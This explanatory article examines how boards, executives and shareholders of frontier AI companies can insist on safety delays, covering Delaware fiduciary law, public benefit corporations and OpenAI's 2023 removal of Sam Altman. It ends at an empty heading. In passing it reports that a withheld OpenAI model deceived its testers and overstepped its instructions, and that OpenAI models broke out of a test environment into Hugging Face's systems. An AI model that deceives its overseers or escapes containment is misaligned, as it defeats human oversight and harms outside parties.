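# Boards, executives and shareholders in frontier AI companies: who can insist on safety

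## Who decides in a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The main ones in December 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. As in any corporation, three groups share the power to decide. Shareholders own the company. A board of directors oversees it, appoints and dismisses its chief executive, and is legally responsible for its major decisions. Executives, also called management, run it day to day. The rules that divide decisions among these groups are called corporate governance, and they developed mostly around disputes over money. In AI companies, they also determine how much testing a model gets before the public can use it and who can insist on more.

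Suppose a company plans to release a new model on the first of March. In February its safety team finds that the model sometimes deceives the people testing it, and asks for three more months to find out why. The sales staff have already promised the model to large customers, and a rival expects to release something similar in April. In most companies, the chief executive initially decides whether to delay the release.

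In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). She said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Because this explanation came from management, the episode is evidence that a company can stop a release late in the day, but not that a board overruled anyone.

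### What each group decides

Shareholders decide least often. They normally elect the directors once a year and vote on a few major matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. They do not vote on when to release a model, but they influence that decision through the directors they elect and, in a listed company, through the share price.

The board hires the chief executive, sets the pay of senior executives, and approves the budget and the largest transactions. It acts by majority vote, so one worried director cannot order anything alone. Most directors also have other jobs.

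Executives decide the rest, which is most of what matters for safety. They decide how many people test models, how much computing power the testers get, which dates go into customers' contracts, and what the board is told. By the time someone asks the directors for three more months of testing, management has usually made promises that make a delay expensive.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually invest in start-ups. They buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and ask for seats on the board. Together they often hold most of the votes, and through the board they can influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. Founders can end up with very little. The paper cites a lawsuit over the start-up NetScaler, in which the venture firm Sequoia had secured 60% of the company and the founder held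 3%. A safety team that asked such a board for a delay would be asking people whose own firms lose money by waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic both departed from this pattern by letting bodies that are supposed to care about more than investment returns choose directors.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sends every release to its board for a vote. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the decision, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It is harder to tell who has the final say at Anthropic from the prospectus it published for its share sale. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a decision.

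### What a board can do when it disagrees

Directors who doubt the March date can start by asking for the test results, an outside opinion, or a meeting with the head of safety without the chief executive in the room. Answering these requests takes time, which is what the safety team wants. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. He testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee's requests for information or for more data before its final review had delayed models many times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, quotes the testimony.

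They can also set conditions. The company might release the model to a few vetted customers first, switch off one capability, or wait until an outside laboratory has repeated the deception tests. This may well be the most likely outcome in the March example, since it gives the safety team part of its three months and the customers part of their model. Such conditions are hard to enforce, because somebody has to check that the company met them, and the people best placed to check work for the chief executive.

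If the company's rules require board approval for releases, a majority of directors can block one by voting no. If the rules leave releases to the chief executive, the directors must first take the decision back. They can generally do so, because the chief executive's authority comes from them, but they have to know in time that a decision is needed. This is one argument for a standing committee. Fan and Nguyen want legislators to require a board-level AI safety committee at every AI start-up. OpenAI's committee already has written authority to halt a release, even when the model stays within the company's own risk thresholds.

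The board's questions and conditions carry weight because it can dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive who is sure of keeping the job can treat a question as a formality and a condition as advice. But dismissal is a poor way to settle a dispute over a three-month delay. The new chief executive inherits the same contracts and customers, and staff and investors may side with the old one. They did so when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

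### Who elects the directors

A board that resists its chief executive can still lose if whoever elects the directors replaces them. The table shows the situation in December 2026. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public benefit.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Publicly traded? |
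|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all directors | No; filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a conventional corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders have about half the votes | Yes, as Alphabet |
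| Meta | Conventional corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Yes |
| SpaceX | Conventional corporation | Shareholders; Elon Musk has most of the votes | Yes, since June 2026 |

The separation of ownership from control is most visible at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at roughly 27% when the restructuring closed in October 2025, yet special voting rights let the Foundation alone appoint every director. Its power to remove them is less clear. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the nonprofit's board the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not apply that word to its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain reads the removal power as non-exclusive, which would mean that somebody else might also be able to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep. A stock market listing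 would make that wording matter more. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had not decided on timing.

At Anthropic, the trust holds a special class of shares that it can use only to elect and remove most of the directors, four out of seven by Stokel-Walker's count. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three and impose the delay, but they might not be able to sustain it. The commentator Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public investors have very little say, although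 they have put in a great deal of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Google, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable body. At Meta and SpaceX the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Directors there could overrule him and vote for the three months, but he could then replace them.

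### Why a board might be stricter, and why it might not

Executives in technology companies usually take much of their pay in shares and options, so a successful launch makes them richer, while a delay that prevents an accident brings them no visible reward. An outside director without options has less to gain from launching on schedule. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the trustees who choose its directors, and gave them no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that being a public benefit corporation is not enough by itself, because that legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public or give them any incentive to do so.

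A stated mission can also help a board stand firm, because it gives directors a reason to refuse that does not depend on profit. On paper, OpenAI's directors go further than most, because they must not consider shareholders' financial interests at all on safety and security issues. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes this commitment, which Delaware's attorney general obtained.

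Expertise also matters, because a director who understands the tests can judge whether a request for three months is reasonable or just habitual caution, and is harder to put off with a confident presentation. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, describe the trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics with the power to elect most of the board. OpenAI's Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board in September 2026. He attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

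Some directors, however, are executives. Altman sits on both of OpenAI's boards. Anthropic's board includes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs it. OpenAI's two boards also have largely the same members, which the company defends as a way to avoid fragmented governance. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

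Directors also depend on management for most of what they know. If the board's papers describe the deception tests as a minor outstanding issue, the directors will not know there is anything to disagree about. Kolter's committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The campaign could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures before then.

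The last difficulty is that people are slow to overrule those who gave them their seat or do business with them. Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Two newer members of both OpenAI boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. In the March example, a director in that position might be one of the people waiting for the model. At Anthropic, the founders helped to select the first trustees. Frazier called the whole design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and thought the founders' role could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

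It is hard to say in general which set of reasons is stronger. Outsiders can check from filings whether a director holds shares, but they have almost no way to check whether that director defers to the chief executive, which could easily cancel out the intended benefits of financial independence.

### A thin public record

Public cases of a board demanding more safety than its executives wanted are few and disputed. The best known is the 2023 dismissal of Altman, but an independent review attributed that decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Kolter gave more direct evidence when he testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no pushback. The public does not know when or why it made these requests. Executives may have accepted the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they were already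 willing to accept. Boards also meet in private, and a disagreement that ends in a quiet compromise does not become public, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often directors and executives disagree.

Executives or staff may be more cautious than the board. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of frontier development, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A chief executive might therefore want the three-month delay but face directors who approved a budget that assumed sales from March. Or the chief executive and the board might both want to go ahead, with only the safety team objecting. The board has the same powers in each case, so if it can dismiss a chief executive for rushing a model out, it can also do so for holding one back.

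## What the law lets directors do when safety costs money

Directors of an ordinary company must act for the benefit of the company and its shareholders, but judges let them decide what will benefit the company and how long shareholders should wait for it. The common claim that directors have a legal duty to maximise profit is therefore mostly wrong. Under such a duty, a board that held back a finished model for three months of testing would be breaking the law unless the tests paid for themselves.

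An American company can choose which state to incorporate in, and that state's law governs what its directors owe shareholders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, all chose Delaware. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware decisions do not bind its directors. Delaware disputes about directors usually go to the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide them without a jury, and appeals go to the state's Supreme Court.

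### How closely judges look at a decision

Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. In a speech, Vice Chancellor Will (2026), a judge of the Court of Chancery, said the duty of care concerns process, not results. Judges want directors to engage with the issues and ask hard questions, and do not expect them to guarantee success. This standard suits safety decisions because extra testing often finds nothing. If three months of tests find no problem with the model, the directors have given up revenue for no visible gain, but they have not breached the duty of care as long as they investigated properly before voting.

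Loyalty means acting for the company, not for oneself or somebody else. A director has a loyalty problem if he votes to delay a model because he owns shares in a rival, or to launch it because his own firm is waiting for it.

When shareholders sue over a directors' decision, the judge normally starts from the business judgment rule, which Vice Chancellor Laster restated in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (April 2026). The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders can disprove part of this, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational, a test that Laster, quoting an earlier decision, called "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates." A decision passes if it was one logical way to advance the company's aims.

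Judges review directors' decisions more strictly when they affect matters in which shareholders have their own rights, such as sales of the company and board elections. Directors then have to show that they acted reasonably, a test known as enhanced scrutiny. If most of the directors had a personal stake or acted in bad faith, they may have to prove that the whole transaction was fair. A vote to delay a model would normally get more lenient review, because the board is responsible for release dates and directors do not usually profit from a delay.

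Laster's case concerned a chief executive who would not accept oversight. Arthur Demoulas ran Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with almost $8 billion in annual revenue, and by all accounts ran it well. He had once told directors, "There's only one boss in the company." Three outside directors, a majority of the five-member board, asked for budgets, investment plans and a discussion of who would succeed him, and got very little. They suspended him in 2025 after hearing rumours that his allies were preparing a walkout, and later dismissed him. Laster found that they had acted in good faith and that the business judgment rule protected them, even though there was nothing wrong with the business. Directors of an AI company could rely on the same reasoning against a chief executive who brought in record revenue but kept test results from them.

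Staff and customers can still side with the chief executive after a ruling of this kind. When an earlier board dismissed Demoulas in 2014, a staff walkout and customer boycott nearly bankrupted the company before he returned.

### Craigslist and the meaning of "Inc."

People who believe that directors must maximise profit usually cite *eBay v. Newmark*, which the Delaware courts decided in 2010. The case concerned Craigslist, a classified advertising website that ran most advertisements for free. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark, the founder, and Jim Buckmaster, the chief executive, owned the rest and controlled the board.

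In 2007 eBay launched a site in the United States that competed with craigslist. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its craigslist shares, and when it declined, they took three steps to limit its influence. They changed the rules for electing directors so that eBay could no longer put anyone on the board by itself. They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the right of first refusal on existing ones, which would reduce eBay's percentage unless it agreed. They also adopted a "poison pill" that would let the other shareholders buy new stock for almost nothing if eBay increased its stake.

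The two men defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture from a future owner who might charge for more of its services. The chancellor, who heads the Court of Chancery, would not accept a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's economic value for its shareholders. Craigslist had chosen to be a for-profit corporation and had taken on eBay as an investor, and, he wrote, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the new election rules stand.

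The decision is narrower than the rule many commentators took from it, that profit must come first. The chancellor applied enhanced scrutiny because the pill restricted what shareholders could do with their stock. He also found on the facts that the talk of culture was a pretext for punishing eBay. For decisions under the business judgment rule, he wrote, the court will not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture eventually benefit shareholders. He did not order craigslist to start charging for its listings.

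A board that wants a safety delay therefore has plenty of lawful reasons to give. A model that deceives its users can drive away customers, prompt lawsuits and attract regulators, and directors can rationally believe that avoiding this is worth three months' revenue. They would be in legal trouble if they recorded that the delay would leave shareholders permanently worse off and that they wanted it anyway, for humanity's sake. A competent company lawyer would probably advise them not to record that, so *eBay v. Newmark* limits how directors explain a delay more than it limits their power to choose one.

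The duty also does not require directors to count losses that fall outside their own company. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta does to the rest of the economy. The court dismissed the suit. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), an article by the firm that defended Meta's board, describes the duty as one to maximise the long-term value of the particular corporation the directors serve. Because the duty concerns long-term value, Meta's board may give up a quarter's revenue for safety. But if a model would mostly hurt people and businesses elsewhere, with little effect on Meta's own value, shareholders cannot use this duty to make the board count that harm.

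### When the company is for sale

Directors have much less freedom to favor safety once they decide to sell control of the company. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Revlon*, they must then seek the best price they can reasonably get. In a cash sale, the shareholders give up their stake in the company, so the directors can no longer argue that caution will benefit those shareholders later.

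The law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the problem with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which closed in 2022, when he spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered far more than the Twitter directors' advisers said the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by turning him down, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police the public square.

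The example simplifies the law a little, because a high offer does not by itself put a company up for sale. In *Lyondell Chemical Co. v. Ryan*, Berger (2009) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that the duty to seek the best price begins only when the board embarks on a deal that will change who controls the company. Twitter's directors could have refused Musk if they honestly believed that shareholders would do better without him, but not simply because they feared for public debate. Their own advisers' valuation would have made that belief awkward to defend.

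Directors are also hard to punish for selling a company badly. In the Lyondell case, the trial judge worried that the board had sold the company in a hurry, without bargaining for better terms or looking for other buyers, but the Supreme Court found no bad faith.

This would matter in a sale, but it doesn't affect a decision about a release date. A safety-minded AI company might run out of money and attract two buyers, one with a careful record and the other offering 10% more in cash. If both offers were equally certain to go through, the directors of an ordinary corporation would have to take the higher one, and that buyer would get the company's models.

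### What changes in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which have separate rules under Delaware law. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their directors to balance profit against other interests but, as it stood in August 2026, sets no weights for them. A board can therefore put safety far ahead of revenue, or somewhat behind it, and still be balancing the two.

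Companies write their own public benefit statements and tend to make them broad. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's statement from charter documents dated up to 2024. It commits the company to developing advanced AI "responsibly" and for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can use this wording to argue for delaying a model, as the responsible choice, or for launching it, because a better model would help many people.

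Under Section 365, directors who strike the balance badly still satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not alone create a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. Anthropic's founders can therefore normally vote on whether to launch or delay, even when they stand to gain or lose money.

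This protection is roughly as strong as the business judgment rule, so directors of a public benefit corporation are not much safer from lawsuits than directors of a conventional corporation such as Alphabet. But they can openly record that a delay will probably cost shareholders money and that they chose it to protect the public. Craigslist's directors could not have done this in 2008, because Delaware did not create the public benefit corporation until 2013. When selling the company, the board could also weigh the price against what the buyer would do with the models. Gadinis used the Twitter example to explain why a company might want this.

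How far a board could go is uncertain, because courts have barely tested public benefit corporations at this scale. ABC News lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems among the few that are publicly traded, all much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

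A board could also fail that test without breaking the law, since nothing in section 365 requires it to put safety ahead of revenue when the two conflict. The company must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. But the board chooses the objectives and standards for the statement, and the company need not publish it unless its charter or bylaws require that. The commitment that Delaware's attorney general obtained from OpenAI is stricter on this point.

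### Who may sue, and what they could win

People whom a dangerous model might hurt cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Only shareholders can sue, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

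For a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is 0.0002% of the company. Shareholders can pool their holdings, so a hundred people with $20,000 of shares each would qualify. An unlisted company of the same value has only the 2% test, so its shareholders would need $20 billion. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion when it listed its shares, the threshold for suing its directors would fall from $20 billion to $2 million.

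A wealthy safety campaigner could afford a $2 million holding, as could any hedge fund that wants faster releases. But the holding is only the first requirement for suing. Suits over a board's decisions are usually derivative, meaning the shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the decision, so a campaigner cannot buy shares after a reckless launch and then sue over it. The plaintiff must usually also show why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether the company should sue.

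The court then applies the test in section 365, which any director who read the board papers and had no personal stake will almost always pass. Even a plaintiff who won would be unlikely to make the directors pay, because Delaware companies can write into their charters that directors do not pay damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large ones do. This protection does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, but under section 365 a failure to balance counts as neither, so long as the director had no conflict of interest and the charter does not say otherwise. Any damages the directors did pay would go to the company.

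A court could still order a board to reconsider, and a lawsuit can embarrass directors or bring documents to light. Some people may consider that worth $2 million. Anthropic or OpenAI could also strengthen the balancing duty by stating in their charters that violating it is a breach of loyalty. Anthropic instead relies on its trust to choose the right directors.

### The duty to watch for danger

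Directors run a greater risk of personal liability if they never arrange to hear about a central danger. Their duty to oversee such dangers is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company accused of illegal payments to doctors. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) gives the two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Both count as bad faith, so the charter's protection against damages does not apply.

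For two decades, these claims hardly ever got past the first hearing. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 in which three people died. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the central allegation was that increasingly serious problems with the company's food safety controls had come to light before the outbreak, and that there was no record of the board ever discussing them. As Skadden notes, the court gave directors great discretion over how to design a monitoring system, but it required them to make a good-faith effort to have one.

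The Court of Chancery followed the same reasoning in 2021, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, group the ruling with other product-safety cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable for failing to oversee how management handled the company's core risks. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings only allowed the lawsuits to go ahead, without deciding whether the directors had done wrong. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

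CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their oversight of "mission critical" safety risks in a form they can hand over when shareholders demand the company's records. In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to those records mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which makes the content of the minutes even more important.

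A model that deceives its testers, or breaks into other companies' computers, seems at least as central to OpenAI or Anthropic as listeria was to Blue Bell. Under this duty, a board there with no regular way of hearing about such behaviour would be taking a serious legal risk. OpenAI's directors also had a public warning in July 2026, when the company's models got into Hugging Face's systems, and a judge would want to know what they did about it. The argument is probably weaker for Alphabet and Meta, because they have large advertising businesses and any one model is a smaller part of the company.

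It is less clear whether this pushes boards towards caution. The duty requires directors to have a way of hearing about danger, but it doesn't limit how much danger they can accept. The business judgment rule protects directors who read an alarming report, discuss it and decide to launch. Blue Bell and Boeing also sold heavily regulated products, while AI companies have had few safety laws to break. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for overlooking a risk when the company itself broke no law. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Laws like it would add legal requirements that directors have a duty to oversee.

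The indirect effect may well be larger. A director who has read that a model deceives its testers, and knows that the minutes record this, has a personal reason to ask what management is doing about it. Most delays begin with such questions, because they take time to answer. The duty could also produce long reports that nobody reads, since a board can satisfy much of it with paperwork.

### One board and a 90-day delay

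Suppose the model in the March example belongs to a listed company worth $1 trillion. The directors read the results of the deception tests, hear from the head of safety and the head of sales, and vote five to two to move the release from 1 March to 30 May. The delay costs the company $2 billion in revenue, as they expected. A rival launches in April, the share price drops, and a shareholder sues.

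If the company is an ordinary corporation, the shareholder will almost certainly lose. The directors informed themselves, and none of them gained from the delay. The delay also needs only a rational link to the company's value, which is easy to supply. If the directors thought the extra tests would remove a 1% chance of an accident that destroyed a quarter of the company's value, the tests were worth $2.5 billion, more than the revenue the directors gave up. No judge would ask for this arithmetic or check the 1%. The shareholder's best hope would be an email in which a director admitted that the delay could never benefit the company, or evidence that several of the five had invested in the rival.

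In a public benefit corporation, even the email would do little harm, because the directors may openly weigh the public's safety in their decisions. The shareholder would need $2 million in shares to sue, and would then have to persuade a judge that no sensible person would have approved three more months of testing.

The same law protects the opposite decision. If the board had voted five to two to launch on 1 March, a shareholder who wanted more testing would have faced the same presumptions and the same slim chance of winning. The oversight duty would not have helped the shareholder either, since the directors had a working system and paid attention to it. If the model had done serious harm, the directors could have been liable for never arranging to hear about the deception tests or for ignoring repeated warnings. They could also have been liable if they knew that the launch was illegal,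 because knowingly breaking the law is bad faith even when it is profitable.

The law therefore lets directors in either kind of company delay a release for safety, and a director who tells the safety team otherwise is mistaken. Directors must inform themselves, vote without a personal stake, monitor the central risks and obey other laws. Within those limits they can choose the release date, and a shareholder who dislikes their choice will usually do better trying to replace them than suing them.

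## OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the following Wednesday he was back, and three of the four were leaving the board. The four directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and no court or shareholder overruled them. The episode is the best available test of how effective a board's strongest power is when the chief executive, the staff and the investors all resist it.

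### Six directors and four votes

In 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, an arrangement it revised in its 2025 restructuring. Investors put money into the company, but the directors sat on the nonprofit's board. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion but had no board seat. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any fellow director without warning or a formal meeting, by agreeing in writing.

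Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on technology policy at Georgetown University. These three held no equity in OpenAI, as the company noted when it announced the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023). Removing Altman took four votes, so the three outside directors needed one of the executives to vote with them.

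Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, is the most detailed public account of how the dismissal came about. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but did not think it feasible while most of the directors were friendly with Altman. That majority ended when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board during 2023. The members of the new majority were not close allies. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

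The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

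### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors announced on Friday that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, though they expected him to stay on as an employee. Brockman quit the same day, and so did three senior researchers. Microsoft had a minute's notice, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024).

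Altman and Brockman fought the removal. McCauley later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she and other directors heard the two were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it even more bluntly than that.

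Over the weekend, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. He was very unhappy with the idea but remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

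On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became the third person to run OpenAI in three days. Late that night, Microsoft announced that it would have Altman and Brockman lead a new AI research team (Fortune, 2023). It also prepared to hire other OpenAI staff.

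On Monday, 745 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among them. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, quoted him as saying that he "deeply regrets" his role in Altman's removal.

The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees who had hoped to sell might instead be left with shares in a company that could soon collapse. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

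By late Tuesday the two sides had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at this stage, and Altman agreed to an investigation. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, he wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

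### Was it about safety?

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have all testified about their reasons for removing Altman, and their accounts largely agree. Toner said in video testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour, and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe artificial general intelligence among such goals (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*).

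Altman disputes this. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

None of these accounts describes a fight over whether to release a particular model. The closest example is in Sutskever's memo, where he accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to OpenAI's internal safety board. OpenAI launched the model that November. Musk's lawyers later went further, arguing that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely said that it did not need one. But Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed that, and that he had relied on what Murati told him.

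Still, the dismissal had something to do with safety. McCauley testified that people increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the company, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Toner has since said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board can't insist on a safety test if it can't trust its chief executive to say whether the test took place. But the directors had not ordered a delay that Altman refused to carry out. If they had, some of the 745 employees who signed the letter calling for his return might have sided with the board, or all of them might have signed anyway.

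### The outside review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns.

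This does not fully clear Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors' Friday statement accurately described their reasons, so the directors did believe that he had not been candid. The published summary leaves open whether they were right. Conduct that does not require dismissal may still justify it, and under the business judgment rule directors do not need to show that they had no alternative.

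The committee was also in an awkward position because Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that the old board had been right would have undermined that deal. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted, so it is hard for outsiders to judge their independence.

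When the review ended, Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI added three directors, set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury that she had worried about the directors who replaced the old ones because they did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

### What the trial added

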